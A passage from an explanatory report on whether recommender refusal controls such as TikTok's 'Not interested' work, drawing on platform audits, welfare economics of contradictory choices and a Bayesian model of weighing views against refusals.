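| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Delete from history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

The figures for use cover only people who knew about the control and had received recommendations they didn't want, and the ratings come only from those who had then used it. Among all users, 44% didn't know about the button that worked best in the audit. If people who get unwanted recommendations are as likely as everyone else to know about it, a little under half of them have ever pressed it. Almost everyone knew about the dislike button, but people trusted it the least of the controls, and both audits suggest they were right.

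Users rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", which contradicts the results of Liu's audit. Their rating is understandable because users can easily see whether a channel has disappeared, while "Not interested" makes some content appear somewhat less often, which is harder to notice.

The button is also hard to find on TikTok, where a user has to long-press the video or look inside the "Share" menu. People who find such buttons often rely on them. Of the 34 people Li and colleagues interviewed, 21 said they marked posts "Not interested", more than used any other explicit control.

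Mozilla's experiment shows that the design of a control affects how often people use it. Rejecting a recommendation takes at least two clicks in YouTube's menus and took one with the button in Mozilla's extension. People with the extra button gave about 80 pieces of negative feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 among people with only YouTube's controls. This difference was not statistically significant because a few very active participants made the averages so variable. When Mozilla left out everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. The button did not reduce how much people watched.

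Even 23 per 1,000 is far more than the one or fewer typical of the Kuaishou users De Toni and colleagues studied. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because Mozilla's include dislikes and deletions from the history, but they suggest that its volunteers were unusually willing to object. A platform could easily get more refusals to learn from by moving the button.

### Watching a clip and then refusing it

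An audit of TikTok comes much closer to isolating the betting user's problem than any of the YouTube experiments. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used sock puppets that watched each clip on a topic and then marked it "Not interested", so TikTok received both a view and a refusal for the same clip.

The researchers, at Northeastern University, also found a way to copy accounts. They recorded the data that TikTok's mobile app sent to the company's servers as an account watched and skipped videos, altered it to look as though it came from a new account, and sent it again. In a test, the feeds of four clones contained about as many cooking videos as the original's feed and considerably more than the feeds of accounts with no history. Cloning let the team give several accounts the same history, have each behave differently from then on, and attribute the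 differences between their feeds to that behaviour.

The study covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. For each topic, an account searched for it, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos in TikTok's "For You" feed, watching everything on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. ChatGPT classified videos as on or off topic using their descriptions, hashtags and similar text. Its labels matched those of human raters about 94 to 96% of the time, but it missed about a fifth of cooking videos, so the cooking figures are probably too low.

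In a pilot with cooking videos, six cloned accounts each went through another 200 videos. Two kept watching the cooking videos, two skipped them, and two pressed "Not interested". Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped, and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the share for an account with no cooking history.

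The accounts that pressed the button had watched the clips, so their feeds should have resembled the 30.5% group's if TikTok had relied on viewing alone. They received less than a third as much cooking as accounts that had refused to watch any, so pressing the button more than offset the effect of watching. This took few presses, since the two accounts were shown only 19 cooking clips (4.75% of 400 videos), or nine or ten each.

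Kaplan and colleagues then repeated the comparison between skipping and pressing, with five runs for each topic. Both reduced how much of the topic appeared over time. Pressing did significantly better than skipping in three of the five runs for cooking, three for fitness and four for sports betting. In the other runs, skipping worked about as well. Scrolling quickly past unwanted clips, as many of Li's interviewees did on purpose, therefore gives TikTok a usable signal, but usually a weaker one than pressing.

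These accounts had unusually simple viewing habits. They watched videos on one topic and skipped everything else, so TikTok had no other interests to base recommendations on, and they pressed the button at every opportunity. Kaplan and colleagues don't expect real users to see effects of the same size. They also note that people who complain the button does nothing may be right by their own standards, because a statistically significant reduction can still leave much more of the topic than they wanted.

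### Relapse

In the pilot, the refusal came moments after the view, so TikTok could treat it as the user's final judgment of the clip. The betting user's ten views on Tuesday came two days after the button presses, with no new objection. Kaplan and colleagues also tested this sequence, in which views follow a refusal.

Each run used two identical accounts that skipped videos on the topic and two that pressed "Not interested" on them. After 200 videos, one account in each pair carried on as before and the other resumed watching everything on the topic. The researchers called it a relapse if the account that resumed watching received significantly more of the topic than its twin over the next 200 videos.

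| Topic | Share of feed after initial watching | Share for an account that skipped everything | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after pressing "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Across the three topics, 11 of 15 accounts relapsed after skipping and 5 of 15 after pressing the button. Explicit refusal gave more lasting protection than skipping, but renewed watching could still override it.

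The researchers counted a relapse only when the difference between paired accounts was significant at the 99% confidence level. A relapse could therefore be less than a full return to the old feed, and some unwanted videos could come back without counting as one. If the account that kept pressing saw four betting clips among its 200 videos, its twin would have to see at least 15 to count as a relapse. Twelve would not count, though someone trying to stop gambling would certainly notice the increase. The accounts also resumed watching for only 200 videos, which a regular user can get through in a day or two, and longer viewing might have brought more relapses.

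Sports betting relapsed least, which is encouraging for the betting user. But with only five runs per topic, the difference between betting and fitness could easily be chance, so the result is weak evidence that TikTok handles gambling more cautiously than recipes. Scarcity might also explain it, since an account can only resume watching betting clips if some appear, and an account with no interests saw just three in 200 videos. However, fitness was equally scarce for such an account and still relapsed in four of five runs after skipping.

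The betting user also pressed the button on "several" clips in one evening, while Kaplan's accounts pressed it on every clip they came across over 200 videos. The user's refusal is therefore probably weaker, and the risk of relapse after Tuesday may be higher than one in five.

### How quickly the results go out of date

The YouTube experiments date from 2021 and 2022, and platforms change their recommenders constantly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier sock-puppet studies in January and February 2025, more than three years after the main one, to find out how well such results last. It tested how location, watching, liking and following changed the feed, but it didn't test refusals.

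The main earlier study found that following an account influenced TikTok's recommendations most, and that watching a video mattered about as much as liking one. In Mosnar's repeat of the study, watching had the strongest effect. The earlier study also found little extra effect once an account watched more than 75% of a video, but Mosnar's accounts got clearly more videos on their chosen subjects when they played a video four times. If watching has gained influence relative to deliberate signals, a measurement of how well a refusal holds up against viewing could become outdated just as quickly.

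Some of the change may come from the methods rather than from TikTok. In some cases, the original accounts had watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others. When the team requested its accounts' data under European data protection law, most of the likes and follows made through TikTok's website were missing. The same happened with ordinary accounts that used only the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. An auditor who pressed a button on the website could therefore conclude that the button doesn't affect TikTok's ranking, even though TikTok had never recorded the press. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem by using the app.

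The results also depended on the measure of overlap. Mosnar and colleagues compared the hashtags on videos recommended to accounts in different countries. Location seemed to have an enormous effect under a strict measure, but much of that effect disappeared under a lenient one that required only one matching hashtag.

Repeating the studies took about nine person-months of work over five months. One earlier study's code was incomplete and another's was unavailable. TikTok changed its page layout during the experiment and banned 20 of the accounts during or after it. These difficulties help explain why nobody has published a yearly measurement of whether "Not interested" works. Platforms have since added controls, such as TikTok's topic settings and Instagram's typed requests, which none of these audits covers.

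### What the users wanted

None of the audits measured what users wanted. Mozilla knew which videos people rejected but not why, and research assistants, not participants, decided which later recommendations were too similar, so some of the "bad" recommendations may have been welcome. Mozilla acknowledges that one rejection need not rule out a whole topic forever, and that what people watched afterwards might have justified similar recommendations.

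Sock puppets have no preferences, so these experiments can't show whether users would want the results. An 88% reduction would please someone who is sick of politics but dismay someone who pressed the button because of a run of near-identical videos. Likewise, when recommendations return on TikTok after renewed watching, that is a failure if the person has given in to temptation but helpful if they have taken up cooking again. The experiments can't show whether renewed watching should count as a change of mind. To find out, researchers would have to ask people about particular recommendations as they came back. Liu's survey covered only how effective people remembered the buttons being.

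The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, came closest because it began with a person who had told it what she wanted. In the first of its two Facebook case studies, described in EDRi's *Algorithms of trauma* (2021), the foundation analysed more than 2,000 adverts shown over two months to a woman it calls Joanna. She had a small child, had lost a parent to cancer, and found adverts about serious illness distressing. About one in five of the adverts concerned health, and Facebook had assigned her 21 health-related interests, including "oncology" and "genetic disorder".

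Joanna switched those interests off. Adverts aimed at people with the deleted interests stopped, but Facebook inferred new interests, such as "Intensive Care Unit" and "Magnetic Resonance Imaging". She also asked to see fewer adverts about parenting. Their number fell at first, but after two months the distressing adverts had returned almost to their original level. In this case, Facebook removed the labels she had refused, but its systems kept drawing the same conclusions from her behaviour.

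A second study, in June and July 2023, examined Facebook's suggested posts rather than its adverts. Panoptykon Foundation's *Martwisz się o zdrowie?* ("Worried about your health?", 2023) reports that a user with health anxiety, again under the name Joanna, received more than 2,500 suggested posts in just under two months, and that 1,416 of them were about subjects she had called toxic, such as sudden deaths and the first symptoms of fatal diseases. For a week she pressed "I don't want to see this" on every post about death or illness. She then stopped and waited for the number to fall, but it didn't.

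Piotr Sapieżyński, who led the study and co-wrote the TikTok audit, thought that Joanna's activity still resembled that of people who engage with such posts, and that this outweighed what she had told Facebook. His explanation fits a weighted score in which engagement can outweigh a refusal, but one person's feed can't confirm it. Without a copy of Joanna's account on which the button was never pressed, nobody can say how many of these posts she would otherwise have seen. It seems unlikely, though, that the button failed because she pressed it too few times. She got an average of 27 unwanted posts a day, so refusing every one for a week would have taken nearly 190 presses, more than four times as many as any of Liu's accounts could make.

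## What does welfare economics say about choices that contradict each other?

Since the 1930s, many economists have judged what is good for people by what they choose rather than by what they say about themselves. A company that trusts Joanna's clicks over her button presses could cite this respectable tradition in its defence.

The economist Paul Samuelson started this tradition in 1938. He proposed that if a shopper buys x when y is also affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for x over y, so economists don't need to measure the shopper's satisfaction. The method only works if people are consistent. Someone who picks x over y today must not pick y over x tomorrow when both are affordable, a condition economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference. If it fails, the purchases imply that x and y are each better than the other.

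Welfare economics, the branch that asks whether a policy leaves people better or worse off, builds on this idea. Bernheim's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016) sets out its three premises: people are the best judges of their own well-being, stable and coherent preferences govern their judgments, and they choose what they think will benefit them. Under these premises, to find out whether Norma is better off with a salad or a sandwich, an economist only has to find out which she would choose. This method gives two answers for the betting user, whose choices contradict each other.

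### Pressing the button is a choice too

When the betting user pressed "Not interested" on Sunday, they stated a preference, but they also chose a feed without betting clips over a feed with them. Pressing it took a few taps, gave up clips the user might have enjoyed, and was supposed to change the feed, whereas telling a survey that one dislikes betting does none of this. If the press were only a statement, revealed preference theory would favour what the user did on Tuesday. Because it was also a choice, an economist who takes choices as the guide to welfare has two choices to explain and no general reason to favour Tuesday's.

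The two choices may not conflict. By Tuesday the clips were already in the feed, and the user could only watch or skip them. Bernheim describes a dieter, Norman, who gets irritated when he has to turn down tempting dishes, so his enjoyment of lunch depends on the menu as well as on what he orders. Someone like Norman might most want a feed without betting clips, but would rather watch the clips than keep skipping them. That person would be consistent in pressing the button on Sunday and watching to the end on Tuesday, and the platform should remove the clips.

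Bernheim adds that an economist couldn't discover this about Norman if Norman lived in a small town whose only restaurant changed its menu every day, because he would never get to choose between menus. Most feed users are in much the same position, since the refusal controls are one of their few chances to choose what the feed offers. So however many betting clips the user finishes, the views alone can't show whether the user would prefer a feed without them.

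A platform could find out whether the user's choices contradict each other by putting a one-tap "no betting clips tonight" button on the clips themselves. If the user ignored the button on Tuesday and kept watching, the choices would contradict each other, because both feeds were available on both days.

### Never choosing y when x is available

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, worked out what economists can still say about a person's welfare when their choices contradict each other. They describe each choice situation as a pair, (X, d), where X is the menu of options and d is an "ancillary condition", which others call a frame. This is a feature of the situation that may affect what the person picks but shouldn't matter to anyone judging the result, such as the time of the decision, the order of a list, or which option is the default.

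They suggest telling a frame from a feature of the options by imagining that someone else makes the choice on the person's behalf. A red car is still red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the option. A user's tiredness when deciding what to watch no longer affects the choice if somebody else decides, so it belongs to the frame. Wednesday's cup final may make betting clips more interesting to watch, whoever selected them, so a user who refuses them in a quiet week and watches them in cup week could be responding to a real change in what is on offer.

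Bernheim and Rangel then replace revealed preference with a stricter relation. Option x is unambiguously better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. In symbols:

x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y

Here C(X, d) is what the person chooses from menu X in frame d, and G is the set of choice situations the economist accepts as a guide to welfare. When a person's choices satisfy the usual axioms and don't depend on the frame, the relation matches ordinary revealed preference.

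The "unambiguously better" relation also can't form a cycle. If a were unambiguously better than b, b better than c, and c better than a, a person faced with all three could never choose any of them, because a better option would always be available. But people do choose something from every menu, so such a cycle is impossible.

Bernheim and Rangel also proved that no other relation can rank more pairs of options without overruling a choice that the economist has accepted. This is because ranking x above y, when the person sometimes picks y with x available, implies that the pick was a mistake.

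Let x be a feed without betting clips and y a feed with them. The user chose x on Sunday and y on Tuesday, so neither is unambiguously better. By this standard, an economist could not fault a platform for either showing the clips or removing them.

The relation is still useful when there are more options. Suppose the user sometimes wants no betting content and sometimes watches a journalist discuss the odds, but never watches a tipster when the journalist is available. The journalist is then unambiguously better than the tipster, and a platform that shows the tipster instead makes the user worse off, whether the journalist or no betting content is best for the user. With prices, the relation can give a range. In Bernheim's example, someone will accept between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on the frame. Owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to that person, and the economist doesn't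 choose a value within that range.

The betting conflict disappears as soon as the economist drops one of the two frames from G:

| Frame dropped | Choice that remains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both | No ranking |
| Late-night autoplay on Tuesday | Sunday's press | A feed without betting clips is better |
| A hasty menu press on Sunday | Tuesday's viewing | A feed with betting clips is better |

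The remaining problem is therefore deciding which frame to drop, and we can't solve it from the choices alone. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a person who prefers one option a day in advance and the other when the moment comes. Some people would trust the advance choice, because distance protects it from lapses of self-control. Others would trust the later one, arguing that people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them and overthink it from a distance.

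Bernheim and Rangel reject the argument that a choice about later choices, such as a refusal, has a special claim. A person can only choose between the advance decision and the later one ahead of time, at the same distance from the later decision as when they made the advance one, so this further choice isn't neutral between them. Ranking it higher would need its own justification, which might be another choice about choices, and so on without end. Such choices can also contradict each other, as they did for the three Xiaohongshu users who switched personalisation off and then on again.

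### What justifies dropping a frame

Bernheim and Rangel's main reason for disregarding choices made in a particular frame is that the person misperceived the options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping out isn't evidence that these visitors want to be hit, because they didn't see the danger.

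Bernheim's 2016 paper defines a mistake without requiring knowledge of what the person really prefers. A choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information available, and chooses differently when they understand them. In his example, Norma picks a closed yellow box over a closed red one because she misremembers it as holding bananas, when it holds pears. If she would pick the red box, which holds apples, after looking inside both, her first choice was a mistake. If she prefers pears to apples anyway, her choice was correct, even though her reason for it was bad.

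Sunday's button press could easily be a mistake in this sense, because the same button can do different things on different pages of one app. Someone who wanted to get rid of one loud tipster, and believed the button did only that, misunderstood what they were choosing. A platform could check for such mistakes by asking users what they think the button will do.

On Tuesday, the user's most likely misunderstanding is about how long they will watch. Someone who starts a clip expecting to stop after a minute, and is still watching half an hour later, has misjudged what pressing play would lead to. A platform could also test this by asking people how long they expect to watch and comparing their answers with how long they actually watch. But a user who knew how long they would watch and watched anyway has made no mistake by Bernheim's definition, even if they regret it later. He rejects regret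 as a test because it arbitrarily favours the person's view after the event over their view before it.

Bernheim also doubts that the long-term view is always wiser. Many cultures value living in the moment, and he notes that people near death tend to regret having worked too much. He suspects that economists who treat a person's patient self as the real one may be successful workaholics telling everyone else to be more like them.

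Bernheim makes an exception for substance addiction. He and Rangel argued in 2004 that repeated drug use damages the brain system that learns which cues predict a reward, so that it exaggerates the reward whenever those cues appear. They therefore disregard choices made in the presence of the cues and rely on others, such as commitments made in advance. For someone addicted to gambling, a similar argument would strongly support the refusal, since a tipster's clip is full of cues to bet. But the argument would need evidence that gambling cues distort people's forecasts in the same way. Bernheim also warns against extending the drug argument to every case in which people change their choices over time, so tiredness alone would not be enough reason to disregard a choice.

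*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists warning signs that are easier to check than brain systems. People's choices are more likely to differ from their real interests under five conditions: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and effects that are spread over time. Tuesday night meets at least two of these, because autoplay starts the next clip unless the user acts, and any losses from betting come later than the fun of watching. If a bookmaker paid for the clip, it also meets the marketing condition. Sunday's press may involve complexity and inexperience, because the user had to find a menu and guess what it did. Tuesday's viewing therefore looks somewhat more suspect than Sunday's press, but the conditions only make a discrepancy more likely.

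Beshears and colleagues also list six ways to find out what people want without taking their behaviour at face value. Three would suit a feed well. A platform could require an active decision, with no default, on whether to include betting clips. It could look at what people settle on after long experience of feeds with and without the clips. It could also look at what they choose once they are well informed, for example after seeing how many hours they spent on betting clips last month.

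Platforms that add up engagement are in effect using a different rule, which Bernheim and Rangel consider and criticise. Under this rule, if someone usually chooses x over y and rarely the reverse, the economist should ignore the exceptions, so ten views easily outweigh a few presses. But the result depends on what counts as one choice. The user watched the ten clips on one evening and pressed the button several times on one evening, so the views and the presses might equally count as one choice each. People may also decide best in the rare situation. A user might think about what belongs in the feed only once or twice a year, perhaps after losing money, and the choices made then could be the ones most worth following.

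Bernheim would allow an economist to disregard choices made in a particular frame for any reason based on evidence, provided the economist states the reason openly so that others can judge it. This condition matters more for platforms than for academics, because a company that earns money from viewing has an interest in treating refusals as hasty and late-night viewing as sincere. When a learned model makes this decision inside a ranking formula, there may be no stated reason to examine.

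*Behavioral Welfare Economics* would override choices in more cases than Bernheim would. It presumes in favour of what people choose, but allows evidence about their welfare to rebut that presumption. This applies to their ends as well as their means, because people may choose ends that make their lives go worse. Bernheim would not override the choice of a user who understands the odds and simply loves betting. He accepts that an analyst might weigh the pleasures and losses differently, but sees no objective basis for favouring the analyst's view over the user's.

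### Estimating what the switchers want

So far we have assumed that the economist knows what a person chooses in each frame, but platforms often see a user in only one frame. Goldin and Reck (2018) developed a method for this situation in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*. It estimates the preferences of a population, not of individual users.

Suppose a platform asks its users whether they want betting clips and makes them confirm an answer. One version of the question has "Show betting clips" already ticked, and the other has "No betting clips" ticked. Of every 100 users, 50 would refuse in both versions, 20 would accept in both, and 30 would confirm whichever answer the platform had ticked.

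The platform can't see these groups, because each user gets only one version. If it assigns the versions at random, it sees 50% refuse when "Show" is ticked and 80% refuse when "No" is ticked. From these two figures it can work backwards. Anyone who goes against the ticked answer must be consistent, as long as the tick only ever pulls people towards itself. So 50% of users are consistent refusers, and the 20% who accepted even though "No" was ticked are consistent accepters. The share of consistent users who prefer to refuse is:

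50 ÷ (50 + 20) = 71%

This requires four assumptions: the tick doesn't change what people prefer, users are randomly assigned to a version, consistent users choose what they prefer, and no user always rejects the ticked answer. If some users do, they pull the estimate towards 50%, so the true figure among consistent users is 71% or higher.

The assumption about consistent users can fail without the failure showing in the data. If the platform varied the tick but asked everyone at midnight, a user could accept betting clips in both versions and still refuse them at noon. Goldin and Reck warn that their method removes only the effect of the frame the researcher varied, and that a bias common to all versions will look like a preference.

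The 71% describes the 70 consistent users and says nothing yet about the 30 who switch. If s is the share of switchers who would really prefer to refuse, the share of all users who prefer it is:

0.50 + 0.30 × s

Since s could be anything from 0 to 1, the share of users who prefer a feed without betting clips is between 50% and 80%, the same two percentages the platform observed. If contrary users might exist, the range widens to between 30% and 100%.

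To get a single number, the platform has to assume that switching is unrelated to what people prefer, which Goldin and Reck call consistency independence. Then 71% of the switchers, about 21 of the 30, also prefer to refuse, as do 71% of all users. Goldin and Reck expect this assumption to fail in many applications. It might fail here because people who feel strongly will untick a box that people who hardly care would leave ticked. If users who hate betting clips feel more strongly than those who like them, most of those who hate them are already among the consistent users, and fewer than 71% of the switchers prefer to refuse. But if the switchers include many people who are trying to stop gambling and struggle to resist whatever they are shown, the figure could be well above 71%.

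Goldin and Reck found that the assumption failed in data on American workplace pensions, where some employees had to opt in and others had to opt out. Employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they preferred to enrol. Those likely to leave the firm within two years were especially likely to prefer not to enrol, which is a sensible choice for them.

One remedy is to compare switchers with consistent users who have similar viewing habits. Suppose that 40 of the 100 users mostly watch at night, and that 8 of them refuse in both versions, 12 accept in both and 20 switch. Among the other 60, 42 refuse in both, 8 accept in both and 10 switch. Consistent night viewers prefer to refuse 40% of the time, and the other consistent users 84% of the time. If switchers resemble the consistent users in their own group, then 8 of the 20 night-time switchers and about 8 of the other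 10 prefer to refuse. That is 55% of the switchers instead of 71%, and the estimate for all users falls from 71% to 66%. This estimate could still be wrong if switchers differ from consistent users in ways the platform hasn't measured.

The other remedy is to change how carefully people decide without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck suggest experiments that make people decide less carefully, such as having them memorise a ten-digit number before they choose. A platform could encourage more care by adding a short pause before the user can confirm. Suppose the pause cuts the number of switchers from 30 to 18, and refusals are now 60% when "Show" is ticked and 78% when "No" is ticked. There are now 60 consistent refusers and 22 consistent accepters, so of the 12 people whom the pause made consistent, 10 prefer to refuse and 2 to accept. This is direct evidence about some of the switchers,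 and it points the opposite way from the comparison of night viewers. The preferences of the 18 who still follow the tick remain unknown.

The betting user is a switcher, so the method can't reveal what this person wants and can at most provide a starting estimate. If most people who refuse in one frame and watch in another prefer the refusal when they have time to think, a platform has some reason to favor the refusal before it knows anything else about the user.

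### Is there a true preference to find?

Goldin and Reck assume that every switcher prefers one option, even though the frame hides which one. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt this. They use the philosopher Daniel Hausman's term "preference purification" for attempts to work out what people would have chosen if they had made no errors. They argue that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychologists have found no such agent.

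Infante and colleagues mainly criticize the work of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who want institutions to nudge people towards what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Sunstein and Thaler's standard example is a cafeteria where people tend to take whatever the manager displays most prominently. Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary customer, Joe, choosing between cake and fruit, and a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how the fruit would benefit his health. Infante and colleagues ask whether SuperReasoner would still be more likely to take the cake if it were at the front.

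They think that SuperReasoner's choice, like Joe's, might depend on the display. The facts about health and pleasure don't determine how to trade one against the other, so perfect reasoning may leave the two options unranked. In that case SuperReasoner breaks no rule of reasoning by following whichever inclination the display gives him. Similarly, the betting user might know everything about the odds, their finances and the pleasure of the clips, and still lean one way on Sunday afternoon and the other on Tuesday night, with no fact about which is the real preference.

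Infante and colleagues don't say this of every inconsistency. When energy suppliers sell an identical product and a customer picks a more expensive tariff because the price lists are confusing, it is reasonable to call that a mistake, since everyone can agree that paying less is better. Betting clips have no such agreed ranking, much like the coffee mugs in a well-known experiment. People given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while people choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Letting the wording double the value seems irrational, but that doesn't show which price is wrong.

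Asking the person to think again may not settle the matter either. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed that his choices between gambles broke his own axioms of rational choice. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. By his axioms, he had to take the safer option both times or the riskier one both times. He redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets, consulted his feelings again, reversed the second choice, and decided that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues don't object to this, but point out that reflecting differently might have led him to reverse the first choice instead. Likewise, a prompt that asks the betting user to confirm the refusal adds a third choice in a third frame. The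 user may be happy to stand by that answer, which matters a good deal, but the prompt may have helped create the preference it records.

The objection is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel than against Sunstein and Thaler, because Bernheim and Rangel define welfare by choices and don't try to recover the preferences behind them. Infante and colleagues still describe their framework as similar to purification, and call its basic criterion rather unhelpful because it leaves so much undecided. Bernheim wrote in 2016 that he considers "true preferences" a fiction, and that people more probably weigh their experiences afresh for each decision, with weights that vary with the context. He keeps the framework because it can accept two conflicting judgments from one person without resolving the conflict. But this means it doesn't settle the betting user's case unless one of the choices rests on a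 misunderstanding.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification more directly. He separates procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. He argues that structural rationality can explain the idea behind purification without an inner rational agent. An economist could then judge preferences by their coherence, whether or not anyone reasons flawlessly, which answers the charge of bad psychology. But the betting user could become coherent either by giving up the clips or by withdrawing the refusal, and coherence alone is no reason to prefer one over the other.

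Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest version of purification, which they call regularisation. An economist modelling unemployment has to give every job seeker one home address, though some have two and some have none, and nobody thinks this shows where they really live. A ranking system likewise has to give each clip a single score, and its designers can admit that they made a contradictory record consistent without claiming to know what the user really wants.

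In 2004, Sugden proposed judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whatever they go on to choose, rather than by how well they satisfy people's preferences. People who know that their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices. By this standard, a platform should focus more on which feeds the betting user can get than on which one the user prefers. An effective block on the whole topic, with betting clips still available through search, gives the user more opportunity than a button that enough viewing can override, because the button doesn't reliably give the user a feed free of betting clips.

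The standard is harder to apply to a block that the user can't lift for a month. On Sunday, the block gives the user the option of being protected on Tuesday, but it also removes an option on Tuesday. Whether this is a gain in opportunity depends on which day's options matter more. A block that the user can lift at any time avoids this difficulty, but a tired user can switch it off at midnight.

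## How can a learning system infer wants from signals that disagree?

An economist can leave open which of two contradictory choices shows what the betting user wants, but a recommender has to fill the feed on Wednesday. It can treat Sunday's refusal and Tuesday's views as evidence of a preference it never observes, and estimate how likely the user is to want the clips. That estimate depends heavily on the designers' assumptions about why people watch things and why they refuse them.

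### A user with two systems

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose real goal is to make its users happy but which can observe only how long they stay. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

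The user in the model has an impulsive system 1 and a deliberate system 2. While system 2 is still interested, each item in the feed is worth v to it on average, and takes time that the user could have spent on something else worth W. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's span. With probability p, which they call its moreishness, the item makes system 1 continue to the next one before system 2 can decide whether to.

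A session therefore has two phases. At first system 2 wants to be there and gains v − W from each item. Once it has had enough, the user stays only for as long as system 1 keeps getting hooked, and every further item costs W. On average:

items watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net value = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

System 2 can foresee all this, so if the net value would be negative, the user stays away altogether. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish:

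| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0, because the user quits | 0 |

Measured engagement rises at every step until the user suddenly leaves. Sessions are longest, at 15 items, when the visit is worth nothing to the user.

Longer sessions can also mean that people are getting more value. If the platform starts from p = 0 and raises the span from 0.8 to 0.9, people watch ten items and get a value of 20. If it raises moreishness to 0.83 instead, they also watch about ten items but get a value of 5. The platform can't tell from session lengths alone which change it made.

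Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most valuable content for only two reasons: either the engaging content is more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement serves users well. Moreish content isn't always bad for users, because what appeals to system 1 may also satisfy system 2.

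The model has no refusal button. System 2 can only stay away from the platform, or leave when system 1 is quiet. A button would also let it change the mix of content. The paper shows that when a feed draws items at random from several sources, its moreishness is the weighted average of theirs. Suppose half the feed is betting clips with a moreishness of 0.9, and the rest has a moreishness of 0.5. The average is 0.7, so the user watches about 2.3 items too many per session. Without the betting clips, the user watches one item too many. If the betting clips are otherwise like the rest of the feed and the other numbers stay as above, honouring the refusal raises the value of a visit from 7.7 to 9 but shortens it from 7.3 items to 6. A platform that judged the change by engagement would conclude that the refusal had made the feed worse.

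A platform could survey people after their sessions to find out which kind of content it has. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The platform could also ask how long people had meant to stay and calculate how far they overran. An average overrun of four items would imply a moreishness of 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising the overrun, because people who never visit have no overrun.

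All of this assumes that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones, which Bernheim and Infante's group resist. The model shows what follows from that assumption but is not an argument for it.

### Ten views against one refusal

Bayes' rule can combine the two signals. It starts with the odds that the user wants the topic. For each new piece of evidence, it multiplies those odds by the probability of seeing that evidence if the user wants the topic, divided by the probability of seeing it if the user doesn't.

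Suppose the odds are even at first. A refusal is 20 times likelier if the user doesn't want betting clips, so Sunday's refusal brings the odds down to 1 in 20 for, or a probability of 4.8%. A completed view is 1.4 times likelier if the user does want them. This is a weak signal, because people finish plenty of videos they don't care about. If the system treats each view as separate evidence, it multiplies by 1.4 every time:

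| Completed views after the refusal | Probability that the topic is wanted, counting each view | Probability, counting all the views as one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 21% | 6.5% |
| 9 | 51% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 59% | 6.5% |
| 20 | 98% | 6.5% |

Nine views outweigh the refusal, since 1.4 to the ninth power is 20.7. After ten, the system infers that the user probably wants betting clips. But if all ten views had a single cause, such as a tired user leaving autoplay on, they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability that the user wants the clips is only 6.5%.

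The first calculation assumes that the views are independent once we know whether the user wants the topic. Under this assumption, if the user doesn't want betting clips, finishing one makes finishing the next no more likely. That is implausible for ten clips in one sitting. The assumption is tempting because it simplifies the arithmetic. In logarithms, each view adds 0.34 and the refusal subtracts 3.0, so the calculation is a sum with fixed weights. It therefore counts ten views from one evening the same as ten views from ten separate evenings.

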